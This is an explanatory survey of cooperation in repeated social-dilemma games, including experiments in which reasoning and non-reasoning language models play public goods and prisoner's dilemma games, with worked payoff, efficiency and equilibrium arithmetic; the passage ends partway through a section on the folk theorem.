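# Cooperation and collective welfare in repeated games among reasoning agents

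## Social dilemmas, repeated play and how collective welfare is measured

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if none do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, uses such games as simple models of many real situations. For example, a town may need a road that every household would use but none wants to pay for, or countries may agree that emissions must fall while each would rather the others made the cuts. Often the same parties face the same choice repeatedly, which changes what is in their interest, because a partner who loses out in one round can respond in the next.

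Whether better reasoning helps or hurts a group in a social dilemma is an old question that can now be studied with language models. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, and Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that models built to reason through a problem before answering tend to cooperate less than models that answer directly, and that groups of them tend to earn less. Much of the theory of repeated games suggests the opposite, that self-interested players who look far enough ahead can keep cooperating because each has something to lose. Comparing the two views requires describing the games, choosing a measure of how well a group has done, and being careful with the word "reasoning", which different studies have used for quite different things.

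### Two stage games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later gave it its name and story to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. Each suspect can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for a minor charge.

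*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts language models into social dilemmas, uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore a strictly dominant action, meaning one that earns its player more than any alternative whatever the others do. The same holds for the column player, so if both choose their dominant action, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by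 cooperating.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Each cell of the table can be checked for this. From mutual cooperation, either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. When only one player cooperates, that player can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. From mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it has the lowest combined payoff of any cell. Flood and Dresher seem to have taken an interest in the game because they saw it as a counterexample to the idea that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

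The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Every player starts with an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. The payoff to each is

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier × total contributions) / group size

with a multiplier greater than 1 and smaller than the group size. Both bounds matter. A point in the pot returns multiplier / group size to the player who gave it, which is less than 1, so giving always costs the giver. But it returns the whole multiplier to the group, which is more than 1, so giving always makes the group richer.

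In the version that Li and Shirado used, four players have 100 points each, the multiplier is 2, and each player gives everything or nothing. If all four give, each ends with 200. If nobody gives, each keeps 100. If three give and one does not, each player receives 150 from the pot, and the one who held back ends with 250. A lone giver ends with 50, while the other three have 150 each. Whatever the others do, a player ends with 50 more points by giving nothing, so contributing nothing is the dominant action, and the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Free-riding means taking a share of what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. With two players who can only give all or nothing, the public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma.

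### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, players play the same game, called the stage game, over and over. A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan that specifies a move for every possible history of play. Repetition allows strategies that a single round does not, such as making tomorrow's cooperation depend on what the other player does today.

The condition matters only if the players may meet again. If both know which round is the last, perfectly rational players will defect from the start, by an argument called backward induction, so theorists usually leave the end open. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability or the shadow of the future. The expected number of rounds is 1 / (1 − δ). Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8 in their main experiments, which gives five rounds on average.

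Two strategies come up constantly. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until a player defects, then defects in every later round.

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He invited people to submit programs and matched every program with every other. Tit-for-tat came first among 14 entries and then among 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of the second tournament running again and repeated the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had another winner. It also benefited from cooperative opponents, since 75% of all moves in the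 tournament were cooperative. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping by accident, tit-for-tat fell out of the top ten, and in a field of 272 strategies most of the leaders had been trained by an optimisation procedure.

Grim trigger is less forgiving and seldom practical (one slip ends cooperation forever), but it makes the arithmetic of repetition very clean. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the other player follows grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns 2 in every round. Later rounds count for less, because they may never happen:

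2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now earns 3 once. The other player then defects forever, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, for 1 per round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is worth keeping up if the first sum is at least as large as the second:

2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ

and so

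δ ≥ (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from defecting against a cooperator and against a defector. Defecting gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), so the expected loss equals the gain at the same threshold, δ = 1/2. At δ = 0.8, steady cooperation yields 10 points and defection 7. At δ = 0.3, cooperation yields about 2.9 and defection about 3.4, so the threat is too weak to sustain cooperation.

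With these payoffs, tit-for-tat has the same threshold. A player facing it could also defect once and then return to cooperating, which earns 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and then 2. This deviation is no longer profitable when 2 + 2δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/2.

The same reasoning applies to the public goods game if every player contributes fully until someone contributes less, after which nobody contributes again. The condition becomes δ ≥ (N − m) / (m(N − 1)), where m is the multiplier and N is the group size. The threshold is 1/3 for Li and Shirado's four-player game with a multiplier of 2, and 1/2 for the three-player game in *CoopEval* with a multiplier of 1.5.

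All these thresholds assume that players know δ. Li and Shirado told their models only that future interaction was uncertain, so one cannot strictly say whether cooperation was an equilibrium in their repeated game. Even when δ is above the threshold, players may not cooperate. Defection by both players in every round is also an equilibrium, at any δ, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that many outcomes between constant defection and full cooperation are equilibria too.

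### Welfare, efficiency and what they leave out

Collective welfare means the sum of the players' payoffs. Adding payoffs assumes that a point is worth the same to every player. The prisoner's dilemma itself doesn't need this assumption, since each player only has to rank the outcomes for themselves. Experiments make the assumption easy by scoring all players in the same points, but it remains a choice. The sum also ignores people outside the game, such as the customers of firms that cooperate to keep prices high.

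Totals from different games are hard to compare, so it helps to convert them into efficiency, the share of the possible gain over the no-cooperation outcome that a group achieves:

efficiency = (actual total − total if nobody cooperates) / (total if all cooperate − total if nobody cooperates)

Suppose two players play ten rounds with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Together they earn 4 points in each of the six rounds where both cooperate, 3 in each of the two where only one does, and 2 in each of the two where both defect, for a total of 24 + 6 + 4 = 34. They would have earned 20 if neither had ever cooperated and 40 if both always had, so their efficiency is (34 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.7.

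Tewolde and colleagues rescale their results in this way, with 0 for everybody defecting and 1 for everybody cooperating, both for the payoffs of single models and for averages over all models. A single player's score can fall outside this range. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a lone defector scores 2 and the cooperator scores −1. A score above 1 for one model therefore doesn't mean that the group has done better than full cooperation.

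In the ten-round example the players also cooperated in 14 of their 20 moves, which is 70%, the same figure as their efficiency. With those payoffs it always will be, because each cooperative move adds exactly one point to the total. The basic public goods game has the same property: every point in the pot adds the multiplier minus 1, wherever it came from. It is tempting to conclude that counting cooperation is as good as measuring welfare. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are enough to break the link. There, two cooperators earn 6 between them and two defectors earn 2, but a cooperator and a defector together earn 5, nearly as much as two cooperators. Compare three imaginary pairs over ten rounds:

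| Pair | Play | Cooperation rate | Payoffs | Total | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both cooperate in 5 rounds, only the first player in 2, neither in 3 | 60% | 18 and 28 | 46 | 0.65 |
| B | The first player always cooperates, the second never does | 50% | 0 and 50 | 50 | 0.75 |
| C | Neither ever cooperates | 0% | 10 and 10 | 20 | 0 |

Pair A cooperates most, pair B earns most and pair C shares most equally. Any of these could reasonably be what a person means by a group "doing well". However, both members of pair C earn little, and only one member of pair B does well individually.

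Sanctions, which are costly rewards or punishments that one player gives another, make the measures diverge in real data. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven copies of a language model play a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens to contribute in each round and a multiplier of 1.6. Players could join an institution whose members could spend further tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. A player earned 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed or punished, and 52 if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished.

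Copies of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most, 18.71 tokens on average, and earned 46.83 a round. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed only 13.71 and earned 48.07. Their efficiencies were about 0.57 and 0.67, respectively. The difference in earnings is too small relative to the variation between runs to conclude that GPT-4o was the better group. The contrast is sharper between two OpenAI models that reason before they answer. Copies of o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting contributed 12.57 tokens and earned 36.95, while copies of o1-mini contributed 5.39 and earned 39.83. The o3-mini result comes from a single run. That group contributed more than twice as much but earned less, and it fell below the 40 tokens it would have had by doing nothing. Punishment explains how this can happen. A contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's wealth, while a punishment token destroys 4,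 the one spent and the three taken away. One punishment token can therefore cancel the gain from more than six contributed tokens, unless it leads to enough later contributions to make up for it.

### What counts as greater reasoning capability

Studies on this subject have used "reason more" and "more capable" in at least five senses, and they hold different things fixed when they compare players.

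The narrowest comparison varies how much a single model thinks before it answers. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps, up to fifteen, before it chose. In a separate test, they asked it to reflect on its first answer and respond again. Because the model stays the same, any change in behaviour must come from the extra text or from the wording of the request for it. Comparing o3-mini at its low, medium and high settings also varies thinking within one model.

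Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 have learned, through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers usually compare a reasoning model with a related model that lacks this training, but other differences between the two could also affect the results. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December of that year; Li and Shirado assume that the two share their training data and algorithms, but outsiders cannot check. Testing the same model with reasoning on and off allows a tighter comparison. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, and Tewolde and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash both ways.

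A model can also be more capable in the sense of being larger, newer or better at most tasks, whether or not it thinks at length. In one-off games, Tewolde and colleagues saw recent models defect almost without exception, whether large or small, reasoning or non-reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six configurations they tested, cooperated with any regularity.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In this setting, capability can mean the size of an agent's neural network. A larger network can represent a more complicated rule for choosing actions from what the agent observes. Such an agent need not use language or deliberate step by step, and its behavior in a social dilemma depends on the rewards it received while learning.

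Researchers usually measure people's reasoning ability with a test of cognitive ability. Scores on these tests reflect lasting differences between people, not how long someone thinks about a particular choice. The title of Li and Shirado's paper comes from a 2012 experiment by David Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Researchers still dispute how to interpret this finding, but it concerns time spent on a decision, so its closest counterpart in language models is a longer chain of thought. The experiment does not show whether people with high test scores cooperate less.

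A result about one of these senses need not hold for another, and may not even hold in a different experiment on the same sense. GPT-4o contributed less often in Li and Shirado's one-off public goods game when it had to write out more steps. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game with sanctions, o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.28 tokens at low to 11.07 at medium and 12.57 in the single run at high. But its average earnings fell from 43.71 tokens a round to 41.47 and then 36.95.

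## The view that more reasoning lowers collective welfare

In a one-off public goods game, anyone who works through the payoffs will find that keeping points earns more than contributing them, whatever the others do. A player who answers immediately may not notice this and may contribute because it seems decent. Those who believe reasoning makes groups poorer argue that longer thinking mainly helps players see the gain from free-riding, and that players who see it keep free-riding when the game repeats. Each of these players can be right about what earns the most in the current round and still end up with less than a member of a group that did not think about it.

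Most of the evidence comes from experiments by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Li and Shirado also draw a parallel with an experiment on people, but later studies have mostly failed to reproduce that experiment's main result.

### Making one model think for longer

Li and Shirado's first experiment tested only GPT-4o, in a single round of their four-player public goods game. They asked it to list a set number of reasoning steps and then give its choice, repeating the request until the number of steps was right. They ran each condition 100 times. With one step, which served as the baseline without reasoning, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials. Five or six steps cut that rate by roughly 60%, and further steps did not restore it. At 15 steps, GPT-4o contributed in 33% of trials.

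In the reflection test, GPT-4o received this prompt after its first answer: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This lowered contributions by 57.7%, to a rate of about 40%.

These are large changes within a single model, but it is less clear that reasoning itself caused them. The instructions never told GPT-4o to maximise its own earnings. They described the rules and said that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared the two, and finished with a step about uncertainty and maximising self-interest. The selfish goal therefore appeared during the reasoning, which fits the view that deliberation pushes a model towards self-interest. But a request for many steps may also make the task look like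 an exam question in game theory, to which the textbook answer is to defect, and a request to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Li and Shirado use the number of steps to measure how much the model deliberates and make no claim about how well it does so.

### Five pairs of models in six games

The second experiment compared five non-reasoning models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers, again with 100 trials for each model and game. Three of the games measured cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player had 100 points to keep or give to the other player, and any points given were doubled. The payoffs were therefore 300, 200, 100 and 0, which are 100 times those in the previous section's table. The public goods game was the one from the first experiment. In the dictator game, a player decided how much of 100 points to give to a partner who had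 none.

| Pair (without / with reasoning) | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |
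| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off / on | 50% / 10% | 100% / 0% | 64% / 0% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in all 15 comparisons, though the difference for DeepSeek in the prisoner's dilemma is too small to be strong evidence. This consistency across five developers is the best single piece of evidence for the view. The dictator game supports it less than the other two games do, because it isn't a social dilemma. The pair has 100 points in total however the first player divides them, so a model that gives less is less generous but doesn't reduce the pair's total.

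The size of the drop in cooperation varies greatly between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it, so a group of thinking Claudes would lose very little. Qwen3-30B went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating when its thinking was switched on. Each comparison uses the same model with thinking on and off, so how much harm reasoning does must depend on something else about the model. Models that don't reason can also fail to cooperate. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, fewer than the reasoning model o1.

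The other three games measured willingness to punish, which matters because free-riding is more attractive in a group where nobody will sacrifice anything to discourage it. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers the model a share of 100 points, and the model states the smallest offer it would accept. If it rejects the offer, both players get nothing. In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, it can do the same to a player who took points from somebody else.

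GPT-4o punished the third-party offender in 98% of trials and o1 in only 59%. In second-party punishment, the reasoning model punished less in all five pairs. In the other two games, the reasoning versions of the OpenAI, Gemini and Qwen models were more lenient than their counterparts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking were somewhat harsher. The evidence that reasoning models enforce norms less is therefore weaker than the evidence that they cooperate less. It is also harder to connect to welfare. Spending 6 points to remove 30 immediately lowers the players' combined payoff by 36 points, and the group can recover them only if the punishment leads to more cooperation later, which cannot be observed in a one-off game.

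In all the games with two options, the cooperative or punishing choice was always Option A, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that they did not randomise the order. This leaves some doubt about the results, because a model that leans towards the first option when it answers quickly would look more cooperative than it is. GPT-4o cannot have a strong bias of this kind, since it chose Option A only 13 times in 100 in second-party punishment, but a weaker one could still inflate its cooperation rate.

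All the models in both papers date from 2024 or early 2025, and later comparisons have produced different results. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected in one-off dilemmas with or without reasoning. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that newer reasoning models tend to respond more strongly to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models do.

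### Ten rounds in mixed groups

A self-interested player should defect in a one-off game, so the results above could simply mean that reasoning models play better. Li and Shirado's third experiment addresses this by tracking players' earnings over time. Groups of four agents, in all five possible mixtures of GPT-4o and o1, played a ten-round public goods game, with 100 runs per mixture. Groups of four GPT-4o agents scored 3,932 on average, and groups of four o1 agents scored 740. Each additional o1 agent in a group lowered the total.

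Li and Shirado call these figures average total payoffs, but they can only be gains above the endowments. Four players who each receive 100 points in each of ten rounds have 4,000 points between them even if nobody contributes, so a group could not have finished with 740. Each contribution of 100 points returns 200 to the group, a gain of 100. With at most 40 contributions, the largest possible gain is 4,000. The GPT-4o groups therefore reached an efficiency of 0.98 and the o1 groups 0.185, which agrees with the o1 groups' cooperation rate of about 20%. With the endowments included, the totals would be 7,932 and 4,740. The GPT-4o groups' total was about two-thirds higher, which is a big difference, but much smaller than the difference in gains, where the GPT-4o figure is more than five times the o1 figure.

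In a mixed group, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. Both facts follow from the rules. A player who keeps its 100 points is 50 better off than if it had contributed them, but each of the other three loses 50, so the group loses 100. Since every player receives the same share of the pot, a player who keeps its points finishes the round 100 ahead of one who contributes.

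According to Li and Shirado, GPT-4o started at a cooperation rate of 95% and o1 at 20%. If the agents start at those rates in every mixture, their expected payoffs in the first round are as follows:

| Number of o1 agents in the group | Each GPT-4o earns | Each o1 earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 195 | – | 780 |
| 1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 705 |
| 2 | 120 | 195 | 630 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 555 |
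| 4 | – | 120 | 480 |

In any row with both models, o1 earns 75 points more than GPT-4o. Replacing one GPT-4o with o1 raises that position's payoff by 37.5 points and lowers the payoff of each of the other three by the same amount. Choosing a model can therefore itself be a social dilemma. If four people each send a model to play for them, each does better in the first round by sending o1, whatever the other three send. But if all four send o1, each gets 120 points instead of the 195 they would each get if all sent GPT-4o.

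The advantage shrank as the rounds went on. GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1, and its decline was steeper in groups with more o1 agents. o1 contributed slightly more in groups with GPT-4o than in all-o1 groups. The two models' behaviour converged, mostly because GPT-4o contributed less. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at 57.5% and settled below 50%. Li and Shirado conclude that o1's free-riding eventually erased any gain it had made over a member of an all-GPT-4o group.

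Li and Shirado did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat, or for how long, because they wanted to avoid the usual drop in cooperation near a known end and to stop the models from drawing on published advice about repeated games. The agents learned of each new round only from a message that reported the last result and announced another game with the same group. The experiment therefore cannot show how o1 would play if it knew the continuation probability. It does show that discovering the repetition during play didn't help. An all-o1 group's cooperation rate stayed at about 20%, even after several rounds with the same partners gave it good reason to expect more rounds.

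### Groups that can reward and punish

People in public goods experiments often contribute generously at first and less in later rounds, and letting them punish free-riders can stop the decline. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models the same opportunity, using a design that follows a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. In that experiment, people contributed 18.3 of 20 tokens on average, and nearly all ended up choosing the institution that allowed sanctions.

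In each of the 15 rounds, the seven players each joined either the institution with sanctions or the one without, then contributed to its pot, which only its members shared. Members of the institution with sanctions saw what the others had contributed before deciding whom to reward or punish. Players saw their own last five rounds and anonymous records of everyone else, but the identifying numbers changed every round. A player could therefore punish a low contributor immediately but could not recognise the same player in the next round. This ruled out strategies that respond to a particular partner, such as tit-for-tat, so cooperation depended mainly on sanctions.

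The contributions of the two kinds of model did not overlap. The four non-reasoning models averaged between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens, and the five reasoning configurations between 5.4 and 12.6. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the groups into four patterns over time:

- In groups of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, players built up high contributions and kept them there.
- Copies of o1-mini abandoned the institution with sanctions and drifted towards contributing nothing.
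- Copies of o3-mini at its low and medium settings kept giving about half their tokens, whatever happened.
- Copies of o1-preview and of o3-mini at its high setting swung between cooperation and defection.

There is little evidence for the swinging pattern. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each of those two configurations only once because of the cost (about $55 per run with o1-preview, compared with 28 cents with Llama), and a single group can swing by chance. They ran each of the other configurations five times.

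The term "free-riders" in the paper's title also fits some of the reasoning models better than others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a player as free-riding when it contributes 5 tokens or fewer, so a model that always gives half isn't free-riding, even though it doesn't cooperate fully. Copies of o1-mini free-rode in 69% of cases and copies of o1-preview in 51%. For o3-mini, the figure was 7% at the low setting and zero at the medium one.

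The models also had to justify every decision, and GPT-4o sorted the justifications into 15 categories. The increasingly cooperative groups cited fostering cooperation in 91.5% of the justifications for their contributions and free-riding in 0.1%. For the increasingly defecting groups, the figures were 28.1% and 28.3%. In one typical justification, a copy of o1-mini wrote that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride". Llama justified contributing all 20 tokens by writing that this would raise the project's earnings, and therefore its own, and might attract rewards.

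Llama's explanation is only partly right. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it, so a higher pot does not by itself repay the giver, although rewards from the others might. Some non-reasoning models may cooperate partly because they fail to account for this. That would not count against the view, which holds that a group can do better when its members don't examine their individual returns too closely.

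The classified justifications are weaker evidence than the contributions. Only o1-mini fell into the increasingly defecting pattern, so the percentages for that pattern describe one model. GPT-4o both played the game and judged the players' reasons, and a written reason may not be what led to the choice. Some form of economic reasoning was also common across groups, appearing in 86% of the cooperative groups' justifications for contributing and 92% of the defecting groups'. The cooperative models mentioned their own earnings but usually connected them to the group's success.

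The response format put each model's justification before its decision, and the instructions for choosing an institution asked every model to reason deeply. The non-reasoning models therefore also did some written reasoning, yet they cooperated. GPT-4o mostly stopped contributing after five or six reasoning steps in Li and Shirado's one-off game, but here it gave 13.7 of 20 tokens.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked whether the contrast between Llama and o1-mini depended on the particular rules. They changed the multiplier, the strength and cost of punishment, and the number of tokens. In a separate test, they rewrote the instructions as a story about a community project. Llama gave at least 85% of its tokens every time, and o1-mini never gave more than about half in the versions with changed rules. The story reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69% to 46%. When the multiplier rose from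 1.6 to 2.5, players lost less on each token they gave and the group gained more, but o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.39 tokens to 1.43. That is odd for a model that supposedly free-rides because it calculates, though each of these variations had only one run, so the drop may be noise.

### How punishment changes the earnings

Low contributions are only part of what makes a group poor in this game. Let c be the average number of tokens that a player contributes in a round, r the average number spent on rewards and p the average number spent on punishment. In the first stage, a player keeps 20 − c and the pot returns 1.6c on average. In the second stage, each player has 20 tokens, spends r + p, and on average gains r from the others' rewards and loses 3p to their punishments. Adding the two stages gives

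average payoff = (20 − c + 1.6c) + (20 − r − p + r − 3p) = 40 + 0.6c − 4p

Rewards cancel out of the formula because they only move tokens from one player to another. The formula assumes that players in the institution without sanctions also receive the second 20 tokens, which the paper's main text mentions only for members of the other institution. An example in the appendix shows such a player with a second-stage payoff of exactly 20, and the results for o1-mini confirm the assumption. Its copies chose that institution 72% of the time and averaged 39.83 tokens a round. They would have averaged less than 29 if they had received nothing there in the second stage.

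With the formula, one can work out how much each group lost to punishment from its contributions and earnings:

| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Earnings if nobody had punished | Actual earnings | Loss to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 18.71 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 14.88 | 48.9 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 14.34 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
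| GPT-4o | no | 13.71 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high | yes | 12.57 | 47.5 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | yes | 11.07 | 46.6 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low | yes | 9.28 | 45.6 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | yes | 9.24 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.39 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The losses are estimates, and the one for o3-mini at its medium setting is the least certain because its earnings per round are inconsistent with its reported total over 15 rounds. The total implies a loss of about 3.7 tokens instead of 5.2.

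The table's averages support the view. With each row counted as one observation, the non-reasoning models earned 45.5 tokens a round (an efficiency of 0.46) and the reasoning models earned 41.1 (an efficiency of 0.09). Lower contributions account for about 3.5 tokens of the 4.4-token difference, and heavier punishment accounts for about 0.9. However, three of the five reasoning rows are o3-mini at different settings, so the average reflects that model more than reasoning models in general.

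The individual rows are less orderly. At its high setting, o3-mini contributed almost as much as GPT-4o, and its contributions added 7.5 tokens per player to the baseline of 40. But each copy also spent about 2.6 tokens a round on punishing others, which destroyed 10.6 tokens per player and left the group poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished. The punishment also failed to secure steady giving, since 30% of the group's contributions were still 5 tokens or fewer. If this single run is representative, costly and ineffective punishment made the group poor, rather than the free-riding that the paper's title describes.

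GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, had a milder version of the same problem. It ranked second out of nine in contributions, behind Llama, and none of its copies ever fell to the free-riding threshold. But it spent nearly 2 tokens per player per round on punishment and ranked seventh in earnings. It earned less than o1-preview and o3-mini at the low and medium settings, although it trailed the medium setting by only 0.07 tokens.

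### The parallel with fast and slow decisions in people

The 2012 experiment by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak used a game with the same incentives as Li and Shirado's. According to Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014), four people could contribute money to a common project, and each unit contributed returned half a unit to the giver. People who had to decide quickly gave more than those who had to stop and think. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in speed, taking an average of 1.85 and 25.89 seconds to respond, respectively.

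Rand and colleagues explain the result with their social heuristics hypothesis. In everyday life people tend to meet the same partners again, so cooperation usually benefits them and becomes a habit. In an anonymous one-off game, cooperating does not benefit them. People who stop to think may notice this, while those who decide quickly follow the habit.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. The *Registered replication report* (2017) combined 21 replications with plans fixed in advance. When it left out participants who had broken the time limits, as the original analysis did, hurried people contributed 10.37 percentage points more than those who had waited, compared with 15.31 points in 2012. But leaving people out can create a difference by itself. People who can read the instructions and answer within a few seconds may be unusual in other ways, so the two groups are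 no longer alike if slow people are removed only from the hurried group. The report found that the results with and without these exclusions, taken together, were consistent with selection bias and no causal effect of time pressure.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give similar results. In *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues analyzed 82 experiments with 29,087 participants that encouraged intuition in several ways, such as time pressure and distracting tasks. They found a small positive effect on cooperation overall, but no clear effect once they excluded six experiments that had asked people to rely on emotion over reason. For altruism, *Altruism, fast and slow?* found an overall effect very close to zero in 22 studies with more than 12,000 subjects.

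Some studies support the hypothesis. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* found more cooperation under time pressure even when the instructions presented the game as a competition. *Is intuition really cooperative?* improved the procedure so that more participants kept to the time limits, and also found an effect. However, it reports that 12 of the 27 time-pressure studies in a 2016 meta-analysis by Rand came from groups unconnected with the original team, and that none of those 12 had found a positive effect.

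The human evidence therefore adds little support to the case about language models, though it doesn't refute it. GPT-4o's contribution rate fell by 63 percentage points between one reasoning step and fifteen, about four times the difference in the original human experiment, so the effect in the model is probably not a copy of the human one, which is small at best. Even if the social heuristics hypothesis were true, it would give the view only limited support, because it predicts that thinking lowers cooperation where cooperating is against a person's own interest. In a repeated game with a high enough continuation probability, someone who thinks carefully may find a selfish reason to cooperate.

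Li and Shirado suggest that the pattern in language models comes from how developers train them. Training with human feedback rewards helpful and considerate answers, which could explain why many models give readily when they answer at once. Reasoning techniques draw partly on programs built to win games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and models that reason in this way may treat a social dilemma as another contest to win. Li and Shirado did not test this explanation. DeepSeek-V3 does not fit the first part well, because it is also built for human users but hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even without reasoning. Li and Shirado also accept that an AI system could show the opposite pattern, acting greedily at first and cooperating after careful thought, and they cite earlier work in which learning algorithms came to cooperate in social dilemmas.

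## The view that better reasoners sustain more cooperation

In a one-off social dilemma, a player who reasons carefully learns only that free-riding gives the higher payoff. In a repeated game, free-riding can also lead to later losses. Those who expect better reasoners to cooperate more argue that cooperation fails because some players stop reasoning once they notice the immediate gain, before they see the later loss. Theory and experiments on people support this argument when nobody knows which round will be the last, but it is harder to defend when everybody knows.

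### The folk theorem

The theoretical case rests on the folk theorem, which uses two concepts, minmax payoffs and feasibility. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is 1, because a player who defects gets at least 1, and the other player can hold them to 1 by defecting too. A combination of average payoffs is feasible if some sequence of moves in the stage game produces it.

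Suppose players observe each other's moves, and take any feasible combination of payoffs that gives every player more than their minmax payoff. If the continuation probability δ is close enough to 1, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs.

To see why, choose a sequence of moves with the desired averages, and let v be a player's average payoff per round. Everyone follows the sequence until somebody departs from it. The others then hold that player to the minmax payoff m for the rest of the game. If g is the most that a player can gain in the round of the departure, departing does not pay when

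g ≤ (v − m) × δ / (1 − δ)

The last factor is the expected number of later rounds. It grows without limit as δ approaches 1, while g stays the same, so the threat is sufficient if the expected future is long enough. For mutual cooperation in the example, g = 1, v = 2 and m = 1, which gives the same threshold of 1/2 as before.

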